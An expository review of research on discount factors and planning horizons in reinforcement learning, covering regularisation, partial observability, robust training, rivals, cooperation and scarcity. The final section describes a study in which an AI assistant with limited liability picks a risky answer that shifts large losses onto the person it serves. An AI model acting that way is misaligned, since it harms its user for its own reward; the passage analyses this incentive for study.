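Many agents never build a model of the environment. They estimate the value V(s) of each state directly, often by temporal-difference learning. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, this method moves V(s) a little way towards r + γV(s′). Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a lower γ does here. The size of each correction depends on r + γV(s′) − V(s), which one can rewrite as

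(γ/γ_eval) · [ (γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)V(s) ]

The expression in brackets is an ordinary update with the full discount factor γ_eval and slightly larger rewards, plus a final term that pulls V(s) towards zero. This term has the same effect as a penalty of λV(s)², with λ = (γ_eval − γ)/2γ. When γ_eval = 0.99, learning with γ = 0.9 is equivalent to a penalty of λ = 0.05, and learning with γ = 0.5 to λ = 0.49.

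Statisticians call such a penalty a regulariser. It reduces the influence of chance features of a small sample but introduces some bias. A programmer who lowers γ to stabilise learning is therefore applying a standard statistical correction, whether or not they think of it as making the agent favour earlier rewards.

The equivalence also suggests that the correction should fail when the data cover the states unevenly. An agent applies the penalty to a state only when that state appears in its data, so it corrects estimates for rarely visited states least, although they are the least reliable. Amit and colleagues confirmed this in randomly generated environments, where lowering γ helped less when coverage was uneven. It helped more when the agent moved slowly between regions of the environment, probably because a short record then represents the whole environment poorly. An ordinary penalty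 on the size of the learned parameters worked about as well as a lower γ.

They also trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps with a deep learning algorithm called TD3, and judged the robots by their undiscounted reward. Values of γ around 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps. The results varied widely between robots, and here the ordinary penalty sometimes helped more than a lower γ and sometimes less.

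Learning algorithms can also fail with a long horizon even when the task's horizon is modest. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports that TD3 failed on a task with episodes of limited length once γ rose above 0.99, and suggests that practical algorithms work only up to some maximum discount factor. In such cases, γ may reflect the algorithm's limits more than knowledge of the environment.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

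More data doesn't remove every kind of ignorance. If the corridors on two floors look identical, a robot can't tell from its camera image which floor it is on. Researchers call this partial observability, and *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) examines how it affects the best horizon.

The Blackwell discount factor is the value of γ above which the best policy no longer changes. At the trap-jackpot fork it is about 0.47, since any agent with a higher γ waits for the jackpot. Planning with a γ above this value brings no benefit even with a perfect model, and it adds error when the model is imperfect.

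Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random environments with ten states each and then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as they merged more states. When all the states looked alike, the factor was zero, and the best policy was to take the action with the highest average immediate reward.

Part of the explanation comes from *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, in which Jiang, Singh and Tewari asked what limits the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. The loss is small if actions barely change which state comes next, or if all states are about equally valuable. For example, if a website's recommendation today has no effect on tomorrow's visitors, the site loses nothing by considering only today. Lefebvre and Durand proved that an agent with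 partial observations has no more influence over its next observation than a fully informed agent has over the next state, and often has less.

The result for the blind agent depends on the simplifying assumption that all states that produce the same observation are equally likely at every step. This leaves out the possibility that the agent's actions gradually move it to better places without its noticing. A blind robot that keeps turning the same way might end up at its charger, and a planner with γ = 0 would miss this.

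Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with γ set to 0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 or 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. With accurate sensors, the agents with γ = 0.98 did best. With moderate noise, some agents with shorter horizons did better than those with the longest. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task. A short horizon can therefore help when observations are poor but still informative, although the evidence is weak because it comes from ten agents per setting on one simple task.

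### Recent tests in deep reinforcement learning

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mixed results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes agents that learned to adjust a search algorithm's settings while it ran. A larger γ tended to produce worse results and less stable learning, and learning was most effective at the usual default of 0.99. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that, in deep reinforcement learning generally, a γ below 1 makes performance much more stable even when the designer wants to maximise undiscounted reward.

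The opposite happened in *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where agents shifted the atoms of a crystal towards a stable arrangement. A higher γ gave better and more stable results when the noise was high, and a lower γ was preferable when it was low. The proposed explanation is that an agent with a long horizon relies less on any single noisy reward. The noise was apparently randomness that the agents added to their own actions to explore, rather than sensor error or a shortage of data. Knowing only that there is uncertainty is therefore not enough to predict which horizon will work best.

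A horizon that is too short can also greatly reduce performance. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network to choose γ for each state, between 0.9 and 0.999. In one version, a flaw in the training objective drove γ to the bottom of this range in every environment for which the paper reports it. This version scored 27.3 on a simulated navigation task, close to the 27.8 of an agent with a fixed γ. On a simulated humanoid it scored 616, against 5,371 for the fixed γ and 6,908 for the version that worked as intended. The resulting horizon of about ten steps was enough for navigation but, judging by these scores, far too short for the humanoid.

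### When the world is less reliable than the agent expects

An agent's model can also be wrong for reasons other than a small sample. In *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, Burk and Averbeck (2023) gave simulated agents fixed beliefs and put them in environments more or less predictable than those beliefs implied. In each of three tasks, they compared a patient agent (γ = 0.99) with an impulsive one (γ between 0.55 and 0.65).

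In a delayed-reward task, the agents chose between a small immediate reward and a larger later one that could be lost at each step of the delay. When the agents expected the later reward to survive each step with probability 0.99 but the true probability was 0.55, the impulsive agent earned more than the patient one. Suppose the agents can take 10 now or wait three steps for 20. The patient agent values the 20 at 18.8 and waits, but receives only 3.3 on average. The impulsive agent, with γ = 0.6, values the 20 at 4.2 and takes the 10. Both agents overestimate the odds, but the impulsive agent's low γ happens to offset the error.

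When Burk and Averbeck reversed the figures, so that the agents expected 0.55 and the true value was 0.99, the patient agent earned more. But it chose the later reward only about 30% of the time, because the expected value of 0.55 made waiting seem dangerous.

The second task involved gathering information. The agents had to guess which of two colours of bead was more common in an urn, and they could draw beads before guessing. They gained 10 for a correct guess, and lost 12 for a wrong one and 0.10 for each bead drawn. The agents believed that the more common colour made up 55% of the beads. When the true share was 75%, the patient agent earned more because it drew enough beads to guess well. When the true share was 54%, the impulsive agent earned more because the patient agent's many extra draws improved its guesses too little to make up for the deductions.

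In the third task, the agents chose repeatedly among three options with unknown chances of giving a reward. Sometimes a new option replaced one of the three. Trying a new option brings a benefit later, and only if the option stays available long enough to use. The agents expected a replacement on 8% of trials. The patient agent earned more when the true rate was below 6%. The impulsive agent earned more when it was above 14%, because it used fewer trials on options that would soon disappear. When the true rate matched the expected 8%, their earnings did not differ.

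The impulsive agent therefore did better mainly where the environment was less predictable than the agent expected. Unpredictability alone was not enough to give it a clear advantage. Burk and Averbeck point out that more accurate beliefs would have helped in the same way as a lower γ. In the delayed-reward example, a patient agent that knew the true odds would also have taken the 10, but it would still have waited whenever waiting was worthwhile.

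In most of the studies above, including Burk and Averbeck's, the experimenters set γ themselves and compared the scores of agents with different horizons. None of them kept γ fixed while varying how well the agent knew its environment, then tested whether training had made the agent less patient elsewhere. Their results are evidence that a short horizon can help a limited learner, but not that such a learner acquires one. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, γ fell because of a flaw in the training objective, and the lower γ reduced the score on the humanoid task.

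### Impatience that comes from noisy forecasts

Ignorance can produce impatient behaviour even when no one has chosen a low discount factor γ. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) describe an agent that values present and future rewards equally but can't foresee future ones clearly. They call its behaviour as-if discounting, because an observer would take it for a preference for sooner rewards.

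The agent wants to know the value u of an event at delay t. From experience, it believes that events of this kind have values spread around an average μ with variance σ_u². It also makes a forecast s, which is correct on average but contains random noise. The variance of the noise is σ_ε²t, so forecasts of more distant events are less accurate. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate is a weighted average of the forecast and μ, and the weight on the forecast is

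D(t) = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_ε²t) = 1/(1+αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u²

The estimate is therefore μ + D(t)(s − μ). Because the noise averages out over many forecasts, the average estimate for an event with true value u is μ + D(t)(u − μ). If μ = 0, this is u/(1+αt), the formula for hyperbolic discounting. Uncertainty about the hazard rate leads to the same curve, but in this model the reward is certain to arrive and the agent is unsure only how good it will be.

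With α = 0.1 and t = 10, the weight is 1/(1 + 0.1 × 10), or one half. On average, the agent acts as if a reward ten steps away were half as large as it is. This is reasonable given the agent's information, because most forecasts of unusually large rewards are partly the result of noise, and an agent that took them at face value would often overestimate the reward.

The hyperbolic shape depends on assuming that the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. If forecasts were equally noisy at every delay, the agent would shrink them all by the same proportion and show no preference for sooner rewards. Ordinary exponential discounting would require the variance to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible.

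The result also depends on the average μ being close to zero. Suppose μ = 1, with α = 0.1 as before. An event worth 3 at a delay of ten steps has an average estimate of 2, which looks like discounting. An event worth 0.5 at the same delay has an average estimate of 0.75, so the agent overvalues it, and does so more as the delay grows. Gabaix and Laibson call this anti-discounting. They argue that μ will often be near zero, since good and bad events are both common and choosing one thing usually means giving up another. This argument is weaker in an environment where every event is good.

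An agent that is unsure of the hazard and updates its beliefs keeps to its plan to wait, but an agent that sees rewards more clearly as they approach may switch to the smaller one when it is near. The second agent treats the switch as a response to better information, so it has no reason to commit itself in advance, unlike the pigeons that learned to peck a key to remove their later choice.

Gabaix and Laibson wrote about people, but something similar may happen in trained agents. A network that learns to predict rewards by minimising squared error should predict the average outcome when it can't tell which outcome will follow. If distant outcomes are harder to predict, its estimates for good and bad long-term plans will be closer together than they should be, while its estimates of immediate rewards remain distinct. The agent would then choose mostly based on near rewards, even with γ close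 to 1. None of the studies above tested for this.

Better forecasts should reduce as-if discounting, and Gabaix and Laibson cite several findings that fit this prediction. People who had an extra hour to think before dividing a task between now and later made more patient choices. Monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract choice task on a screen, but they showed very little discounting when the screen presented a foraging problem with similar timing.

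## Does facing an adversary or a rival shorten an agent's horizon?

An agent that doesn't know its environment overestimates some outcomes and underestimates others. An adversary makes these errors one-sided by picking whichever outcome hurts the agent most. In one widely studied version of this problem, preparing for the worst outcome changes the best policy exactly as lowering the discount factor would. In other versions, it makes the agent avoid dangerous places, sometimes by taking a longer route. Rivals compete for the same rewards without aiming to harm the agent, and they can make a distant reward more or less attractive.

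### Training for the worst case

Robust training optimises a policy to do as well as possible in the worst environment within a stated set. Engineers use it because a simulator never quite matches the world in which the agent will run, and they build the set around that simulator. Mathematically, this is a game against an imaginary opponent called nature, which chooses what happens after each action.

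Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, defined the set with a contamination model borrowed from robust statistics. If p is the simulator's probability distribution over next states, nature may replace it with

(1−R)p + Rq

where q is any distribution at all. In other words, the simulator is right with probability 1−R, and with probability R nature puts the agent in whatever state it likes. A delivery robot trained with R = 0.1 must plan as if one step in ten could land it at the bottom of a stairwell.

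Nature always does the most damage by choosing the state with the lowest value in the whole environment, V_min. If the agent takes action a in state s, its worst-case value is therefore

r(s,a) + γ(1−R)·E[V(s′)] + γR·V_min

where E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state according to the simulator. The last term is the same for every action, because V_min is a single number and the agent can't change R. It cancels when the agent compares actions, which leaves the comparison that an ordinary agent with discount factor γ(1−R) would make.

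The values of later states contain the same extra term, so one more step is needed. Since the agent receives γR·V_min at every step whatever it does, these terms add up to γR·V_min/(1−γ(1−R)) in every state. Adding the same amount to every state leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, proved this result. (The last line of their printed proof omits the factor γR from the sum, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

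With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891 and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9. A reward of 20 ten steps away is worth 18.1 to an ordinary agent but only 6.3 to the robust agent, which would choose a reward of 10 now instead.

A 10% chance of termination at each step has the same effect on the best policy, but robust training has this effect even if nothing goes wrong during training. The agent still takes the 10 if it then runs in a world that matches the simulator perfectly.

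Wang and Zou built the contamination model into Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state. When they trained agents in an inaccurate simulator, the robust version earned much more reward than the ordinary one. But the cancellation implies that ordinary Q-learning should eventually reach the same policy if its discount factor is lowered to γ(1−R). Wang and colleagues present this as a sign that the contamination model is limited.

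### A test on a racing track

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, used the equivalence to train agents in a car-racing game. The agents had to cover as much track as possible while obeying limits on driving slowly and driving near the edge. The baseline agent had a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 steps. Two robust agents had discount factors of 0.925 (R of about 2.6%) and 0.90 (R of about 5.3%), which shortened the horizon to 13 and 10 steps.

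The researchers then changed the car's power, inertia, braking or steering and scored every agent with γ = 0.95. The agents trained with lower discount factors obeyed the limits under more of these changes. When the steering changed, they sometimes also covered more track.

Here a short horizon helped agents cope with conditions they hadn't trained in, although the results average only three random seeds. The reason for the gain is less clear, because the robust agents differed from the baseline only in γ, and a lower γ can also stabilize an agent that learns from limited data. Zhang and colleagues chose the horizons themselves, so the experiment can't show that preparing for an adversary by itself makes an agent short-sighted.

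### Where the equivalence fails

The worst-case term cancels only if it is the same for every action, which requires the implausible assumption that nature can move the agent to any state. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a gust of wind can push a drone to a nearby position but not to the other side of the map. They restrict nature to neighbouring states, those the agent could reach in one step by some action. The worst neighbouring state depends on where the agent is, so V_min is no longer a single number, and the agent can improve its worst case by choosing where to go.

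Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can reach a reward of 20 by two paths. The short path takes five steps along a ledge, and falling ends the run with no reward. The long path takes ten steps through a walled corridor, where the agent can only step forward or stand still. With R = 0.1, each path has the following value to an agent that has just started along it.

| Path | No adversary | Nature can send the agent anywhere | Nature can use only neighbouring states |
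| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, along the ledge | 19.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Long, through the corridor | 18.1 | 6.3 | 17.9 |

If nature can send the agent anywhere, walls offer no protection, and the agent has more reason to take the short path than it would without an adversary. If nature can choose only among neighbouring states, the worst it can do in the corridor is hold the agent in place for a step. The long path then keeps nearly all its value, and the robust agent should take it. An observer who knew only the delays would think this agent was more patient than an ordinary one.

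A larger uncertainty set can break the equivalence in another way. Wang and Zou note that the contamination set lies inside the total variation ball, where nature can move up to R of the probability from any outcomes to any others. (They call the ball "less conservative", which seems to be a slip, since giving nature more options can't improve the worst case.) Suppose action A leads for certain to a state worth 10, while action B leads with equal probability to a state worth 22 or one worth 0. With R = 0.1 and a worst state worth 0, contamination reduces A to 9 and B to 9.9, so the agent still prefers B. In the total variation ball, nature can take the whole 10% from B's good outcome, which reduces B to 8.8. A stays at 9, so the agent now prefers A. Both actions lead to their outcomes at the same time, so the switch reflects risk aversion rather than impatience.

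The agent's actions may also affect how exposed it is. If driving slowly lowers R from 0.1 to 0.02, a patient agent has a reason to accept the delay, much as repairs were worthwhile in the earlier maintenance example. The reverse can happen if the agent can escape exposure altogether by safely ending the run. With γ = 0.99, R = 0.1 and a worst state worth −100, each exposed step carries a penalty of 9.9, so the agent would often end the run at once, even with large rewards ahead. Zhang and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the worst state is a dead end with no further reward or penalty, so that V_min is zero.

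### Adversaries that learn

Engineers can train a second agent to disrupt the first, instead of solving for the worst case mathematically. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained simulated robots while an adversary learned to apply destabilising forces to their bodies. They reported the robots' rewards, including after changes to the robots' mass and to friction, but did not test whether the robots had come to give less weight to distant rewards.

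Total reward isn't enough to tell whether training against an adversary shortens an agent's horizon. A robot that leans forward less while walking may be guarding against a push, or it may be giving less weight to later progress, and either would change its total reward. A direct test would train two groups of agents with the same γ, only one of them against an adversary, and then compare how much weight they give to later rewards when no adversary is present. None of the robust-training experiments above did this.

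The corridor example suggests what such a test might find. An adversary that can only push the robot is closer to Hwang and Hong's nature than to an adversary that can send it anywhere, so the robot should mainly learn to avoid positions where a push would be harmful. A generally shorter horizon seems more likely if the adversary can ruin any plan at any time, whatever the robot does.

### A race between patient agents

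A rival can act as a simple hazard. If a passing animal might take the fruit piling up under a tree, a patient agent has the same reason to collect it early as it would if it risked being cut off.

The answer changes if the rival is also planning when to collect. Suppose two perfectly patient agents watch a pile that grows by one unit per step. The first to collect takes all of it, and they split it if they collect together. If one agent plans to collect at 20 units, the other does better by taking 19 one step earlier than by sharing 20. The first agent should then plan to collect at 18, and so on. This undercutting stops only when the pile holds one or two units, because collecting earlier then gains nothing. Each agent gets at most 1 unit, although each would have received 10 if both had waited for the pile to reach 20.

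Neither agent discounts the future. Each collects early because the other would otherwise collect first. If one left, the other could wait indefinitely.

### When one forager explores and the other stays

Rivals can also make waiting more worthwhile. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) analyses two foraging agents on a line of sites. Both start at one end, where they can collect a reward of 1 on every step. A larger reward that neither knows about lies at the other end, and the sites in between are empty. When both agents are at the same site, they split its reward.

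Each forager has a fixed exploration rate ε. With probability 1−ε it moves towards the best reward it has found so far, or stays there if it has already arrived, and with probability ε it moves to a random neighbouring site. A forager with ε = 0 never leaves the near reward, while one with a high ε finds the distant reward sooner but keeps wandering away from it. The foragers discount future rewards by a factor γ close to 1, usually 0.9998, which gives an effective horizon of 5,000 steps.

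A lone forager should explore only if the distant reward is large enough to make up for the time spent travelling. If a rival that never leaves shares the near reward, that reward is worth half as much whenever both are there, while no one else is using the distant one. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that this halves the threshold for exploring. For example, if a lone forager should explore once the distant reward is more than six times the near one, a forager with such a rival should explore once it is more than three times the near one.

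A rival that explores has the opposite effect, because it leaves the near reward to the forager that stays and may take half of the distant reward. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a forager never gains more from exploring when its rival explores than when its rival stays.

These effects can lead identical foragers to behave in opposite ways. When the distant reward is 2.1 times the near one and four steps away, there are two kinds of Nash equilibrium, in which neither forager can do better by changing only its own exploration rate, ε. In the first, one forager explores with ε = 0.30 and the other never leaves, while in the second, both explore with ε = 0.28. An observer of the first might conclude that only one forager was patient, although both have the same discount factor, γ = 0.9998.

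The pair's combined discounted reward is 11,082 when only one explores and 9,357 when both do. When both explore, they often leave the near reward uncollected and have to share the distant one whenever they meet there. Both would be better off if one of them stayed behind. Yet when Wolfe and Plotkin let the foragers adjust their rates in small steps, 83% of starting points led to both exploring. In this case, competition usually produced too much searching for the distant reward.

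A simple signal solves the problem in this example. If a forager that finds the distant reward alerts the other, the best strategy is for both to explore with ε = 0.36 until one succeeds, and for the other then to stop exploring. Their combined reward rises to 11,362. The second forager stops because it has learned that the first is already using the distant reward, not because it has become less patient.

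Foragers can also get stuck at the near reward. If the distant reward is at least two steps away, two foragers that never explore will not start exploring through small changes, however large that reward is. Exploring with a small probability ε loses time in proportion to ε, but the chance of taking several steps in the right direction is much smaller, roughly proportional to ε raised to the number of steps. Larger changes might help, but the foragers never try them. A lone forager gets stuck for the same reason, so competition isn't the cause. The simulated populations of Villmoare and colleagues got stuck at a near reward in a similar way.

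Wolfe and Plotkin calculated these results for two agents with one simple exploration rule, rather than training neural networks. A forager that could commit to a long search and then stop would avoid much of the loss caused by a fixed ε, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to more capable learners.

### Environments that don't last

In an extension of the model, the patch runs out with probability κ at each step. Both foragers then return to the near reward in a new patch of the same layout, with no memory of the distant one. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that the best exploration rates are the same as in a permanent patch with discount factor γ(1−κ), provided the foragers would still prefer the distant reward after finding it. If κ is 0.001 and γ is 0.9998, the effective horizon falls from 5,000 steps to about 830.

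A discovery in the old patch is worthless once that patch has gone, even though the foragers survive and go on collecting rewards in the new one. Replacing the patch multiplies the total discounted reward for every pair of exploration rates by the same factor, so the ranking of the pairs does not change. A forager should therefore treat a discovery as having a limited life, even if the forager itself expects to live forever.

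Shorter horizons raise the threshold for exploring, so frequent turnover favours staying at the near reward. The same forager should explore more readily if it moves to a patch that lasts. Turnover thus makes a short horizon optimal where it occurs, without giving the forager a lasting preference for early rewards.

### Shared resources among trained agents

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used deep learning to train two agents in a similar conflict. The agents gathered apples that grew back after a delay, and each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. They learned to fire more often when apples were scarce and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful.

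The researchers also varied γ, and agents with a higher γ, which gives more weight to future rewards, learned to attack more readily. They explained that firing takes time an agent could use for gathering, and the benefit comes only later, when the agent has the apples to itself.

*A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-pool Resource Appropriation* (2017), by Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, used a game in which agents could overharvest apples. Apples grew back faster when there were more uneaten apples nearby, and a patch stripped bare never grew back. An agent that trained alone learned to leave enough apples for regrowth. When twelve agents trained together, they became good at gathering and, for a time, quickly destroyed the supply. Later they learned to drive one another away from patches with a beam, and the harvest recovered.

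The comparison with the lone agent is the best evidence about why the groups took apples early. The lone agent used the same kind of learning algorithm and still learned to wait, so a low discount factor can't explain the overharvesting. In a group, other agents could eat any apple that an agent left on the tree. Once agents could keep others away, leaving apples became worthwhile again. But rivals also make learning harder, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Some of the early overharvesting may have come from this difficulty rather than from the incentive to take apples before others did.

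Later work reduced overharvesting by changing how agents responded to one another's rewards, without making them more patient. In *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) penalized some agents when their rewards differed from those of others. In a harvesting game much like the one with twelve agents, agents penalized for earning less than others punished those that took too much, and the group harvested more sustainably.

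### Cooperation and the discount factor

Patience matters when cooperation depends on the threat of later punishment. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

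Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A player that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1−γ). A player that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1−γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1−γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14.

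Now suppose that after each round there is a 50% chance that a newcomer who knows nothing of the past replaces the other player, which lets a defector escape punishment. How the player treats the current partner doesn't affect its rewards with later partners, so those rewards cancel when comparing cooperation with defection. A player with γ = 0.9 should therefore discount future rewards from the current partner by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 per round, which is below the threshold. Counting only rewards from the current partner, cooperating is now worth 5.5 and defecting 5.8.

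For a player with γ = 0.9, cooperation breaks down once the replacement risk exceeds about 44% per round. With γ = 0.6, it breaks down at about 17%. Even a player that doesn't discount future rewards stops cooperating if the risk exceeds 50%.

The player that defects at γ = 0.9 is as patient as before. If a reliable source offered it 10 now or 15 in two rounds, it would value the 15 at 12.2 and wait. Replacement has only made its later rewards depend less on how it treats a partner. If newcomers could find out how it had behaved and continue the punishment, cooperation would again be worthwhile at γ = 0.9.

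A known final round can undo cooperation even without replacement. If both players know that the game lasts exactly 100 rounds, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last one. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happens before it, neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 99, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round, even at γ = 1. Training in episodes of fixed length could have this effect on agents that can tell which round they are in. A random ending with the same average length avoids the problem, because every round might be followed by another.

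A high γ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because when both players always defect, neither has a reason to change. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained agents with a γ of 0.96 on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were negative but equally spaced, so the threshold was again 0.5. Ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting, while agents that accounted for how their own behaviour would affect the other agent's learning mostly cooperated with partners that cooperated. Both kinds of agent were patient enough to cooperate, so the ordinary learners defected because of how they learned, not because of a short horizon.

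## Does scarcity make agents impatient?

The apple-gathering agents fought more when apples were scarce, but an agent without rivals can also face scarcity, and different kinds have very different effects. Rewards may be few and far apart, which favours a longer horizon. The run may end when the agent's budget runs out, which can make the agent either very careful or reckless, depending on how many rounds remain. Or the agent may have to meet some minimum immediately, so that even a patient agent takes the near reward.

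### Rewards that are few and far apart

Samiei and colleagues varied the spacing of rewards directly. Their agent collected 40 items worth 1 each on a grid in MiniGrid, a collection of simple simulated rooms. The researchers scattered half the items around a centre on one side of the grid and half around a centre on the other. The standard deviation σ of the scatter ranged from 1 to 10 cells, so the layouts ranged from two tight clusters to a wide spread. For each layout, they trained agents with ten discount factors. Nine of these gave effective horizons that roughly doubled from 2 steps to 512, and the tenth applied no discounting.

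Agents with a horizon of 16 steps did best when σ was between 1 and 5, and those with a horizon of 32 steps did best when σ was between 6 and 10. An item 30 steps away has a weight of 0.14 with a 16-step horizon and 0.39 with a 32-step horizon, so an agent with the longer horizon has more reason to set out for it. Reducing the number of items per cluster from 20 to 2 also favoured higher values of γ, especially when the items were widely scattered.

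This kind of scarcity therefore calls for more patience. But agents with the longest horizons didn't score highest even in the sparsest layouts, although the score counted every item in full. One likely reason is that an agent with γ = 1 values an item the same whenever it collects it before the run ends, so it has little reason to hurry. It must also estimate rewards over thousands of steps.

Other tasks in the same paper needed longer horizons. When the agent had to reach a single goal worth 40 points, horizons between 32 and 512 steps did best. In a set of four rooms with eight small rewards and a 36-point jackpot that disappeared after 2,116 steps, the best horizon was 128 steps.

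Samiei and colleagues also built an agent that learned its horizon during training. It learned a set of values for each of several discount factors (γ), and a small network learned how to weight each set. The agent trained on the three tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each. While it gathered scattered items, the network gave most of the weight to discount factors from 0.5 to 0.97. After the switch to the single goal, the most heavily weighted factors were between 0.875 and 0.998 in all but two of the ten runs. The weighting was less reliable in the four rooms, where four runs settled on horizons of 32 to 128 steps but five gave more weight to less suitable ones.

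In this experiment, training adjusted the agent's horizon to the layout of its rewards and tended to lengthen it when the reward lay in one distant place. The agent kept learning after each switch, so the experiment can't show whether a horizon learned in one task would persist in another if learning stopped.

### When to leave a shrinking patch

Scarcity can also make an agent spend longer on a nearby reward without making it less patient. Biologists study this with patch foraging, in which a patch of food yields less the longer an animal stays, and a fresh patch is some distance away. According to the marginal value theorem, a forager that doesn't discount future rewards should leave when the patch's current rate of yield falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. Longer journeys lower that average, so the forager should stay longer in each patch.

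Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, tested whether trained agents learn this. Their agents moved through a simulated 3D world with two patches. A patch gave a reward of 1/30 at first and about 1% less on each further step, and entering one patch refilled the other. The researchers trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors, and varied the distance between patches from episode to episode.

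If a forager stays n steps and then travels for T steps, its average reward per step is proportional to (1 − e^(−0.01n))/(n + T). This average is highest when

e^(0.01n) = 1 + 0.01(n + T)

A forager that doesn't discount should therefore stay about 86 steps when the journey takes 50, and about 115 when it takes 100. The trained agents also stayed longer when patches were farther apart, by 9.6 steps for every extra metre. Each agent's γ was the same at every distance, so the longer stays did not come from a change in its discounting.

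The agents stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than the marginal value theorem prescribes. Discounting should lengthen stays, because an agent that leaves must travel without reward before it reaches the fresh patch. In the example with a 50-step journey, lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 lengthens the best stay from 86 steps to about 109. Wispinski and colleagues simulated the best stay for each agent's own γ, and the agents exceeded it by an average of 0.9 steps, with a standard error of 2.8. Discounting accounts for nearly all of the average overstay, though the agents still stayed slightly too long or too short at particular distances. Agents with a higher γ also overstayed less.

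An observer who only timed the visits might not be able to tell whether an agent discounts future rewards. A stay of 109 steps is optimal both for an agent with γ = 0.99 and a 50-step journey and for one that doesn't discount and has a journey of about 88 steps. The same ambiguity may affect studies of people, who overstay in computer versions of the task. Wispinski and colleagues point out that mushroom pickers in the wild leave at about the time that would be optimal without discounting.

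### A budget that can run out

In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) analysed a survival bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random rewards. In this version, the agent starts with a budget b and plays for at most T rounds. Each reward, positive or negative, changes the budget, and the run ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent maximises its total expected reward over those rounds without discounting.

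The hazard now depends on the agent's own choices, as it did for the machine that could pay for maintenance. The budget also limits what the agent can lose. If it has 10 left and an action costs it 100, it loses only the 10 and then stops. The reward that matters to the agent is therefore the clipped reward

max(−b, R)

where R is the full reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, as when the owners of a bankrupt company lose their investment but don't have to pay its remaining debts.

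The value of an action is its expected clipped reward plus the expected value of the later rounds, which is zero if the budget runs out. Clipping makes gambling more attractive because only part of a large loss counts, but the agent also has a reason to be cautious, since it can collect the value of the later rounds only if it survives.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant answers a person who will end the conversation if their accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. That satisfaction is the assistant's budget. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme, very detailed one.

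| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward in full | Expected reward with a budget of 10 | Chance that the conversation survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 90% |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 95% |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant scores the moderate answer at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the extreme answer at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so it picks the extreme answer. The person receiving the answer bears the full loss of 100 if it goes wrong, and would do better with the moderate answer, which is worth 7 to them, than with the extreme one, which is worth 4.5.

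The distortion extends beyond nearly empty budgets. At any budget b between 20 and 100, the moderate answer is worth 7 in the last round and the extreme answer is worth 9.5 − 0.05b, so the assistant still chooses the extreme answer when its budget is below 50.

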